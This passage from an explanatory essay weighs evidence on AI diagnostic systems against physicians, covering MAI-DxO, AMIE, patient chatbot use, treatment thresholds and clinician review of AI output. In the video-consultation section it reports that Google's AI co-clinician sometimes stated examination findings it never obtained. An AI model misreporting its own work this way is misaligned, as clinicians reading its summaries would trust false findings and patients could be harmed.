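Microsoft's researchers objected that tests like these leave out much of a diagnostician's work. Dominic King, who runs the company's health AI unit, says in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Whoever wrote the summary had already chosen which questions to ask and which tests to order.

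Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 of the journal's conferences, published between 2017 and 2025, into a test called SDBench. The *Science* paper of October 2026 uses the same basic method. A case runs as follows:

1. The physician or machine reads a short opening, such as that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils, and antibiotics have not helped.
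2. At each turn, the physician or machine can ask about the history or examination, order a test by name, or commit to a diagnosis.
3. An LLM called the gatekeeper, which has the complete case file, supplies only the finding requested. It rejects vague orders such as "blood work" and does not interpret results.
4. A program adds up the bill, at $300 for each visit plus the price of every test, taken from an American health system's 2023 price list.
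5. When the physician or machine commits to a diagnosis, another LLM, the judge, compares it with the published one and gives it a score from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that the patient's treatment would be largely unchanged.

When a test does not appear in the case file, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. In early trials, Nori and colleagues had it reply "Not Available" instead, but the player could infer from this that the patient's real doctors had not thought the test worth doing. The gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so its invented results could give the answer away. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. Other physicians regraded 112 of the judge's decisions and disagreed with five, mostly because they found the judge too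 strict.

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), makes a single LLM play five doctors in turn. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best tell these diseases apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that contradicts it. The fourth proposes cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help, and the fifth checks the others' work for invalid test names and contradictions. After this debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

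In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. With the panel, the same model considered in the first round which toxic substances a patient could get in a hospital, and asked whether this patient had drunk hand sanitiser. The patient had, and a blood test for toxic alcohols confirmed the diagnosis by showing raised acetone. The total cost was $795.

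One good question replaced several expensive tests, as often happens in medicine. It worked so well partly because the gatekeeper always answers truthfully, whereas a real patient who has been drinking hand sanitiser on a ward may well deny it.

### The results of Microsoft's tests

In the 2025 preprint, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain attempted the 56 most recent cases and solved 19.9% of them. The best physician solved 41%. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and their median experience was 12 years. Nori and colleagues had told them not to use search engines, LLMs or any other outside source, because they might have found the published case online. This precaution was reasonable, but it made the comparison unrealistic because doctors can and should look things up in practice.

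The *Science* study repaired this by letting physicians consult reference materials, including textbooks and the internet. The main results appear in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, and SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* adds the score of physicians without references:

| Cases | MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
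|---|---|---|---|
| 304 *New England Journal* cases | 83.2% | 36.1% | 22% |
| 325 emergency visits | 80.3% | 46.8% | – |

Reference materials narrowed the gap on the journal cases by a little under a quarter. This supports the argument from human limits more strongly than any of the earlier evidence about reading does. A physician who can search the internet still has to think of what to search for, which is often the hard part when the disease is unusual. Nori and colleagues explain their results similarly, arguing that the models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth.

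In the first row, the physicians attempted only the 56 cases that the developers had held back, as Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı* notes, while MAI-DxO's score covers all 304. This difference probably did not favour MAI-DxO, because AI systems in the preprint tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set.

Microsoft says that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as those the physicians ordered. But its most accurate setting is not its cheapest, as the preprint's figures for o3 illustrate:

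| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with the panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The budget setting was cheaper and more accurate than the physicians, while the most accurate setting cost more than twice as much as they did. According to Türkiye Gazetesi, a cost-conscious setting in the *Science* study reached about 81% on the journal cases. The costs are list prices for tests in written cases, so they are a poor guide to what a hospital would save. They also exclude the later cost of a wrong diagnosis.

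### What the panel added

Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt solved 78.9% of the journal cases at a cost of about $8,400 per case, according to Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026). The panel raised accuracy by about four percentage points and cut the cost by about $3,000. On the emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference to accuracy or cost.

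The panel helped some other models much more. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* gives the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, inexpensive Google model. The business news site Inc. Russia gives those for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

| Model, on the journal cases | Alone | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% |
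| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

With the panel, GPT-5.5 gained about 15 points and finished with the highest score of the three models. This doesn't fit a Microsoft spokesperson's statement to reporters that gains naturally shrink as models approach a ceiling, though the results for GPT-5 and the weaker Gemini model do. Without the panel, GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5, so a newer model is not necessarily a better diagnostician when given only a short prompt. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel.

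The comparison between GPT-5 alone and the physicians matters more to the dispute over automation than the panel does. GPT-5, a general-purpose model that anyone could buy access to, solved more than twice as many of these cases as physicians with reference materials. Microsoft's engineering mainly made the process cheaper.

### From test cases to patients

The journal's editors choose conference cases that are difficult, instructive, and eventually diagnosed. In every case used in the test, someone had already ordered the investigation that settled the diagnosis. Patients in ordinary practice may never be diagnosed, and some get better before anyone finds out what was wrong.

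Healthy people are also missing from these tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients in their journal cases were healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure false positives. The emergency cases do not fill this gap, because all of Brodeur and colleagues' patients and all of Microsoft's 325 visits ended in hospital admission. Both studies therefore excluded patients who were sent home, such as those whose chest pain turned out to be indigestion.

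The effect could be large. Suppose an emergency department sees 1,000 people and admits 200, and a machine correctly diagnoses 160 (80%) of those admitted. If the machine also wrongly names a serious disease in one in ten of the other 800, 80 people would get tests they don't need. If it does so in half of them, 400 would. The machine would score 80% in these studies in either case, because they counted only admitted patients.

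Some of the journal cases may have been in the models' training data, although the cases are behind a paywall. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing cases from before and after o1-preview's training cut-off. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, not a significant difference. But the percentages imply that only 34 of the 143 cases came after the cut-off, too few to rule out a modest effect. Microsoft held back 56 cases from 2024 and 2025 for the same purpose, and most of them were newer than the training data of the models in its preprint. This protection is weaker for GPT-5.5, which came out later.

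Memorisation is still an unconvincing explanation for the results as a whole, because o1 also did better than both physicians on the confidential records of the 76 emergency patients.

The quality of the text is harder to dismiss, because clinicians had prepared everything the models read, whether as a polished case report or as notes in a record. In Microsoft's test, the gatekeeper replies in clinical language, so a player who asks about the abdomen learns what a clinician felt there. Brodeur and colleagues concede that tests built on such careful work may overstate how well a model would do with messier information, and neither study covers information that nobody recorded.

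Comparing the AI systems with generalists also favored the systems. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, and is not expected to name the subtype alone. Microsoft's comparison included no specialists or hospital teams. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether a system with such breadth should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital. The answer depends on what care the patient would otherwise get. The result is very encouraging for places where the nearest specialist is a day's travel away, because a lone generalist is the right comparison there, but not in a city like Boston, where specialists are nearby.

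The two studies are also less independent than they look. All 76 of Brodeur and colleagues' emergency patients came from Beth Israel, and Microsoft's emergency cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of anonymised records from the same hospital. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote both papers, and Mustafa Suleyman and King, who promoted the company's results to journalists, co-wrote the Microsoft paper. These links do not make the results wrong, but a study at a hospital in another country, with different patients and note-taking habits, would be a better test than a third study from Boston.

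Finally, both studies mostly score whether the correct diagnosis was named. The judge's scale distinguishes a diagnosis that gets the general category right from one that would probably lead to harmful care, but the headline figure counts both as wrong. The 17% of cases that MAI-DxO missed could therefore include more or fewer dangerous mistakes than the 64% that physicians missed. The score doesn't cover treatment or follow-up. The count of cannot-miss diagnoses comes closest to measuring danger, and it is one of the few measures on which o1-preview had no clear advantage over physicians.

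### Newer models and contrary findings

The models' errors are weak evidence against current AI systems, because the models tested are already old. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, well over a year before the Harvard study appeared. According to SMARTmania, the Microsoft study does not include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5, the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Earlier generations improved quickly. On the same 70 journal cases, GPT-4 listed the exact or a very close diagnosis in 72.9% and o1-preview in 88.6%.

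If newer models continue that trend, the published scores underestimate what models can now do on these tests. Higher scores would still cover only the same kinds of patient, so solving all 304 journal cases would not show that a model can recognise a harmless headache.

Other research from 2026 is less favourable to LLMs. Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, published a study in *JAMA Network Open*. The hospital group announced it under the heading *ai chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*. M3 Global Research, which cites both this study and the Harvard one, describes a consensus among researchers that AI should support clinicians, not replace them.

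Microsoft's preprint also describes weak reasoning in a model that solves most of the journal cases. Nori and colleagues read cases in which o3 gave different diagnoses with and without the panel. Without the panel, the model seemed to settle too early on its first diagnosis, as it did with the patient who had drunk hand sanitiser. This resembles premature closure, the most common thinking error that Graber's team found in doctors.

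Outside researchers can now check Microsoft's results, because Nori, Daswani and colleagues have released the program that runs the test in *SDBench*. The journal cases require a licence and the hospital records require training and a data agreement, but five invented cases are free to use. Running the test on a newer model should be fairly easy. Testing whether the results hold for ordinary patients will require new cases, including many with unremarkable diagnoses.

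Testing with real patients has started. Inc. Russia reports that Google and Beth Israel published a study in *The Lancet* in October 2026 in which AMIE, Google's diagnostic system, took part in urgent care visits while doctors watched in real time. Microsoft plans its own study in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel. Patients who agree will talk to MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its advice with the doctors' decisions. King told reporters that the study could begin within months, though the company has not set a date. Many people in emergency waiting rooms turn out to have nothing serious, so the study could measure false alarms, which the *Science* studies could not do.

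## What a clinician learns and decides at the bedside

People who defend human oversight often appeal to bedside judgement, which covers three activities. Clinicians gather evidence by taking a history, examining the patient and noticing when someone looks ill. They interpret each result using what they know about the patient. They also decide with the patient what to do. A machine might manage one of these and fail at another. In the tests that *Science* published, clinicians had already gathered the evidence.

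### One patient with chest pain

A 68-year-old man tells an emergency doctor that he has had indigestion since breakfast. He presses a fist against his breastbone as he speaks, and his face is grey and sweaty. He says he has not had the pain before, but his wife says he gave up mowing the lawn a month ago because it brought on the same ache.

His ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, is inconclusive. A blood test shows slightly raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. In most people with his symptoms, that would suggest a heart attack. But he has chronic kidney disease, which can keep troponin raised for years, and the doctor finds a nearly identical result from last spring. The doctor orders a second sample in three hours, because a heart attack would make the level change.

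They then have to decide whether to do an angiogram, in which a cardiologist threads a tube into the heart's arteries, injects dye to find a blockage and usually opens it. The dye could damage his kidneys further. His brother spent years on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood when the kidneys fail, and he dreads needing it too.

| Activity | What the doctor learned | What a text-only system would have received |
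|---|---|---|
| Gathering | He calls the pain indigestion | The word "indigestion" |
| Gathering | Fist on the chest, grey face, sweat | Nothing, unless someone described them |
| Gathering | He stopped mowing the lawn | Nothing, unless his wife joined in |
| Interpreting | Troponin is slightly raised | The number, if someone entered it |
| Interpreting | It was just as high last spring | The old result, if it could search his record |
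| Deciding | He dreads dialysis | His answer, if it asked |

### How much the history contributes

Several studies have tried to measure how much each step contributes to the final diagnosis. *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?* (Benseñor, 2003) summarises the best-known ones, and *Clinical Skill* adds a study from India.

| Study | Diagnoses credited to history | To examination | To tests |
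|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton, 1975 (80 patients) | 82.5% | 8.75% | 8.75% |
| Peterson, 1992 | 76% | 12% | about 10% |
| Indian study | 78.6% | 8.2% | 13.3% |

These figures support text-based systems more than they support the case for bedside diagnosis, because a patient can type a history. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* reports that ChatGPT, given only the history, matched the correct answer in 76.6% of 30 written cases.

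However, the history helps more with some complaints than with others. Sandler's 1979 study of 630 patients found it decisive in 56% of diagnoses. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* reports that, among 243 patients with chest symptoms, doctors diagnosed only 41% correctly from the history alone. Physical examination did not improve that figure, so the man with chest pain needs blood tests more than he needs a physical examination.

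Hampton's doctors had also read a referral letter before they met the patient, so some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote it. In all these studies a doctor took the history, whereas patients who describe their symptoms to a chatbot have to decide for themselves what to mention.

### When patients consult a chatbot themselves

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well people do this in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios in which the participant was ill, and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group relied on whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

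| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the LLMs | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with an LLM did no better than the control group. The transcripts suggest that users left out important details and, when a model did mention the right condition, often failed to pick it out from its other suggestions. Two users described a bleed around the brain to an LLM in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

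The participants were healthy people working from a script, and a person in real pain might describe it more or less fully. The three models date from 2024. But even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right level of care only a little more than half the time, so more careful descriptions from the participants would not have fixed those errors.

ChatGPT Health, a more recent product, has the same weakness. In a study cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), it recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *CARE-Bench* also cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Many wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician, which is the decision on which these systems have done worst.

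### Consultations by video

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) conducts the consultation itself, so the patient doesn't have to know which details matter. In a comparison that *Nature* published in 2025, patient actors consulted either AMIE or a primary care doctor by text chat, and specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. Doctors rarely consult by text chat, so the format put them at a disadvantage.

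Two studies used video instead. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, May 2026) compared a Google system called AI co-clinician with three experienced physicians. Ten trainee doctors played the patients in 20 scenarios and marked each consultation. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) compared a video version of AMIE with ten primary care doctors in 100 scenarios. Professional actors played the patients, and a separate panel of doctors marked the consultations.

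| Average score | AI co-clinician (May) | Doctors (May) | AMIE (August) | Doctors (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | 51% | 73% | 74% | 47% |
| Treatment | 69% | 88% | 79% | 67% |
| Communication | 75% | 92% | 85% | 68% |

The doctors did better than Google's system, AMIE, in the May study but worse in the August one. AMIE had improved by then, but the doctors' examination score had also fallen by 26 points. The scenarios, markers and marking schemes had all changed, so we can't tell from the table how much of the reversal is due to AMIE's improvement. In August, the doctors tended to ask questions while AMIE had patients perform movements for the camera, and the marking scheme gave credit for the movements. Nagda and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether these extra movements are worth the patient's effort.

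AMIE put the right diagnosis first in 91% of the August scenarios, compared with 77% for the doctors. When the top three suggestions counted, the gap narrowed to 98% against 90% and was no longer statistically significant. A text-only version of AMIE diagnosed about as accurately as the video version. This fits the older evidence that diagnosis depends mostly on the patient's history, but it also reflects the choice of scenarios, which covered only conditions that an actor can imitate. An actor can't make his skin turn grey, for example, and the study left out skin diseases for this reason.

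AMIE also missed a good deal on video. In separate automated tests, it scored 3% at recognising nystagmus, an involuntary flickering of the eyes, 24% at recognising tremor and 29% at judging a patient's emotional state. In one consultation, the patient moved the wrong knee and AMIE did not detect the mistake. Neither an AI system nor a doctor can press on an abdomen over video to feel whether it is rigid.

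More worryingly, Shah and colleagues found that AI co-clinician sometimes reported examination results it had never obtained, such as stethoscope findings, apparently because they fitted its suspected diagnosis. A doctor who later read its summary would have no reason to suspect that nobody had listened to the patient's chest. In a scenario about unstable angina, chest pain that can precede a heart attack, it sent the patient to the emergency room but would not recommend specific next steps such as an ECG or a troponin test.

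### AMIE with real patients

Actors know which disease they are portraying and are trained to reveal it consistently. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic, who chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This appears to be the study that *The Lancet* published in October. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it, but never had to.

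Eight weeks later, reviewers read the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first for 55 patients (56%), in its top three for 73 (about 75%) and somewhere in its list for 88 (90%).

This is a good result for a system that could not examine patients, hear their voices or open their records, but it probably somewhat overstates how well AMIE did. For 52 of the patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the reviewers relied on a clinician's opinion. The clinic had sent AMIE's list to the clinicians before the visit, and some of them may have adopted its suggestions. The study also excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or seemed to need emergency care, so the man with chest pain would not have qualified.

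Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of diagnoses or the safety of plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. Brodeur and colleagues attribute this partly to the clinicians' access to the record and the examination. A randomised trial would be a fairer test, and Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces one with Included Health, an American healthcare provider.

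### Knowledge that clinicians cannot put into words

Some philosophers would expect any such system to miss something, however many sensors it has. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He had earlier described a medical student who listens to a radiologist discussing chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs, with some spidery blotches between them. After a few weeks the student begins to see the lungs and the signs of disease in them, though nobody has given the student a rule.

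Kathryn Montgomery, a literary scholar who taught at a medical school, applied a similar idea to the whole of clinical work in *How Doctors Think* (2006). She argues that medicine is a practice that uses science, rather than a science itself, and that its central skill is what Aristotle called phronesis, practical reasoning about what to do in a particular case. Doctors learn maxims that contradict one another. For example, they learn to look for a single disease that explains everything, but also that a patient can easily have several. They learn from experience which maxim to follow.

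Tacit knowledge counts against automation only if machines cannot acquire what people cannot state. Rule-based programs such as MYCIN could not acquire it, but image classifiers can, because they learn from labelled examples much as Polanyi's student did. They too cannot explain what they detect. Tacit knowledge is therefore an obstacle mainly to systems that learn from text, which can learn only what somebody has written down.

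In a 2012 *BMJ* study, Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues tested whether a doctor's unexplained feeling about a patient has diagnostic value. Family doctors in Flanders examined sick children and judged 3,369 of them not to be seriously ill, but six of these children turned out to have a serious infection. In 46 of the 3,369 cases, the doctor had recorded a feeling that something was wrong despite the reassuring examination, and two of those 46 children had a serious infection.

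So the feeling was wrong about 96% of the time, yet a child who aroused it was about 24 times as likely to be seriously ill as the average child in the group (2/46 against 6/3,369). Only two of the children who aroused it were seriously ill, so the estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that doctors notice something they can't name. The researchers could identify part of it, because doctors were more likely to have the feeling when a child was drowsy, did not laugh or breathed abnormally, and when the parents were worried. A camera could record most of these signs, and a chatbot could ask the parents whether they were worried.

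The practical reasoning Montgomery describes is harder to reduce to signs that a sensor might detect, because it concerns what to do after gathering the evidence.

### Why the same probability can call for different treatment

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Treating someone who has it brings a net benefit *B*, and treating someone who doesn't does harm *H*. Treatment is worthwhile on average when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

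*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Rearranging gives the treatment threshold:

*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an angiogram and the treatment that follows prevent 12 deaths or further heart attacks per 100 patients having a heart attack. The dye seriously damages the kidneys of 2 in 100 people with healthy kidneys and 5 in 100 people with kidney disease, whether or not they are having a heart attack. For every 100 patients having a heart attack, the net benefit is therefore 12 minus the harm. The last row of the table is for a patient who considers kidney failure twice as bad as another heart attack.

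| Patient | Harm | Net benefit | Threshold | At 30% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 2 | 10 | 17% | Treat | Treat |
| Kidney disease | 5 | 7 | 42% | Wait | Treat |
| Kidney disease, dreads dialysis | 10 | 2 | 83% | Wait | Wait |

If the doctor puts the chance of a heart attack at 30%, a man with healthy kidneys should have the angiogram, but the man with kidney disease should wait for his second blood test. If that test raises the chance to 60%, most people with kidney disease should have the angiogram, but this man should not, given how he feels about dialysis. A more accurate diagnosis would change the estimated chance of a heart attack, but not his threshold for having the angiogram.

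A machine could do all the arithmetic here, and it may estimate the probability and the medical harms better than a doctor. But neither the machine nor the doctor can look up how much this man minds dialysis. Doctors sometimes assume they know such things and are badly wrong. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn reported in the *BMJ* in 2012 that doctors thought 71% of women with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of the women did.

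The remedy is to ask the patient, and software can do that too. According to Google, a version of AMIE for managing long-term disease matched 21 primary care doctors in its overall reasoning and made more precise plans. But the patients were again actors, who did not have to live with the treatment.

### Whether patients want a human diagnostician

Patients also have preferences about who diagnoses them. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) report a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is published in advance) with 1,762 American adults. Everyone read about the same "Doctor M", who had average experience. Some were told nothing about AI, and others were told that the doctor never used it, or used AI such as ChatGPT moderately or extensively. Participants then rated, from 0 to 1, how likely they were to seek the doctor's help.

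| What participants read | Average intention to seek help |
|---|---|
| The doctor does not use AI | 0.63 |
| No mention of AI | 0.50 |
| Moderate use of AI | 0.34 |
| Extensive use of AI | 0.30 |

The effect is large, and it held across age groups, education levels and political parties. But the experiment measured trust in a doctor who uses AI, so it doesn't show whether people would choose a doctor over a machine. Some participants may have concluded that a doctor who needs ChatGPT isn't very good. Participants also weren't told how accurate the AI was, and they answered in June 2024, when fewer people had used such tools. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who used AI often.

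People seem to care a lot about accuracy when they are told about it. In *Medical AI*, Wighton (2026) describes a 2026 survey experiment in which 3,000 American adults chose between pairs of imaginary visits for a rash. The AI's performance influenced their choices more than anything else, but a clinician's presence still raised the likelihood of choosing a visit by 18.4%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026). In an older study cited by Chen and Cui, 94% of patients would accept AI assistance in skin cancer screening, but only 41% would accept AI alone. Most people apparently want both the AI and a doctor, but these findings don't show what they would choose if the doctor made the result less accurate.

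The evidence is mixed on whether patients prefer doctors for their empathy, as many doctors expect. In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, evaluators compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions from an online forum with those that physicians had posted. The evaluators rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', as the blog Healthcare Economist reports. But the evaluators were health professionals, not the people who had asked the questions, and the physicians were volunteers writing short replies to strangers, which is very different from talking to a patient in person.

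Results from spoken consultations are less one-sided. In May, empathy was one of the areas where doctors most outperformed AI co-clinician. In August, the actors saw no significant difference in empathy between AMIE and doctors, but the doctors had to keep their cameras off and so could not reassure anyone with a facial expression.

Patients also respond to who they think is speaking. HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* (2025) describes a survey in which people slightly preferred messages written by AI but were more satisfied when told a human had written them. In the Boston clinic, most patients found AMIE polite and attentive, yet fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Some patients evidently want kind words to come from a person, even though a chatbot can produce them.

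### Which limits engineers could remove

Equipment could supply much of what a text-only system lacks. A camera could show it the man's grey face, and access to his record would give it last spring's troponin result. A nurse could hold a digital stethoscope to his chest, or press on his abdomen and report what it felt like. AI co-clinician's invented findings are a fault that better training or a check against the video might fix. Some of these limits already seemed to be shrinking between May and August 2026.

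The man has a right to refuse the angiogram however good the technology is, even if the diagnosis is certain. That right is a reason to leave the decision to him, but it gives a doctor no more authority over him than it gives a machine. If software explained the choice clearly and he understood it, his consent could be as well informed as if a doctor had explained it. Whether anyone would then be accountable for a bad outcome is a separate problem.

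A human is harder to replace when the patient can't say what he wants. If a man who may need dialysis arrives unconscious, someone has to speak for him, usually his wife together with a clinician, because no sensor can show how he feels about the treatment. A patient may also want a person to examine him or to tell him that he has cancer. An equally accurate machine doesn't satisfy that wish, though a health service with too few doctors may have to ask how long he is willing to wait for one.

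Consent also limits what an automated system can observe. A doctor who notices a patient's shaking hands or low mood does so in passing, but a system that looks for the same signs may have to record and analyse video of the whole visit. Some patients will refuse, and the system will then have to diagnose them from what they choose to type.

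## What happens when a clinician checks an AI diagnosis

The physician review that the World Medical Association requires could make diagnoses more accurate or, as Emanuel expects, less accurate. The effect depends on how often the AI is wrong and how well clinicians can tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

### When checking raises accuracy

Suppose an AI system's diagnosis is right with probability *a*, and a clinician reviews every diagnosis. When the AI is wrong, the clinician corrects it with probability *d*. When the AI is right, the clinician spoils its answer by settling on a wrong one with probability *f*. The accuracy of the two together is:

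joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

The first term covers the right answers that survive the review, and the second covers the wrong answers that the clinician corrects. Checking helps only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers, so (1 − *a*)*d* must be greater than *af*. Rearranging gives:

*d* ÷ *f* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right, which are 4 for a system with 80% accuracy and 19 for one with 95%. The table shows the results for a clinician who corrects 40% of wrong answers and wrongly changes 5% of right ones, a ratio of 8.

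| AI accuracy | Corrected per 1,000 patients | Spoiled per 1,000 patients | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84% |
| 89% | 44 | 44 | 89% |
| 95% | 20 | 48 | 92.25% |
| 99% | 4 | 50 | 94.45% |

The same clinician who improves a mediocre system makes a very good one worse. To break even with the 95% system, the clinician would have to correct 95% of its mistakes instead of 40%, or wrongly change about 2% of its right answers instead of 5%. Meehl's warning that people see too many broken legs is about *f*, the share of right answers the clinician wrongly changes.

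Both rates would probably change as the system improved. Its remaining mistakes would be harder to spot, so the clinician would correct fewer of them. But a clinician who had learned to trust the system would overrule it less often, and one who never overruled it would do neither good nor harm. So the formula alone can't show that checking a better system makes care worse.

A correction rate of 40% is at least plausible. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation and clinicians kept out the other 48 (42%).

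### Weighing mistakes by their harm

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. To weigh them, let *C* be the average harm of a mistake that the clinician corrects, and *S* the average harm of a mistake that the clinician introduces. Checking then reduces total harm if:

*d* ÷ *f* > [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] × (*S* ÷ *C*)

Checking the 95% system can still benefit patients even though it lowers accuracy, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose the 20 mistakes the clinician corrects are missed heart attacks, while each of the 48 new mistakes leads only to an unnecessary scan. If an unnecessary scan counts as one unit of harm and a missed heart attack as ten, checking prevents 200 units and causes 48. At these rates, checking reduces harm whenever the corrected mistakes are, on average, more than 2.4 times as harmful as the new ones.

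The conclusion about the 80% system can also reverse. Checking raises accuracy but harms patients if the 80 errors the clinician corrects concern harmless rashes and the 40 correct answers the clinician overrules are warnings of cancer.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often following an AI system's medical advice risks severe harm. It used 100 real cases in which a generalist had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases by how much good or harm each would do. Following the AI's advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, while doing nothing would have risked it in 37%.

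More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the AI left out something the patient needed. These are probably the hardest errors for a reviewer to catch, because a clinician who reads a list of five sensible steps may find nothing to object to and has to think of the missing sixth step without help.

### What the trials found

A trial in late 2023 started much of this debate. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which physicians had access to GPT-4 awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

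GPT-4 raised the physicians' scores by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), although on its own it scored far higher than they did. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians did not know how to prompt it well, and 14 of the 50 had used it at most once. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, points out that the trial did not test this explanation or any other, and that the interval allows for a modest benefit. The score for GPT-4 alone comes from only 18 answers, three for each case.

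The same group's second trial, on managing a patient's care, supplied the physicians' scores for the comparison with o1-preview. Its preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, describes two groups of 46 physicians. In the published results, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), took about two minutes longer per case and did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Because the marking scheme was lenient, they may have gained some of those points by writing longer lists.

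In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better-designed tool would help more with diagnosis. They reused the six cases from Goh's first trial and instructed GPT-4 to form its own opinion, compare it with the physician's and criticise both. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 answered first and could then revise their answers.

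In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France. Those in the AI group gave their own diagnoses first, then read GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their diagnoses.

| Cases and model | What the figures measure | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
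|---|---|---|---|---|
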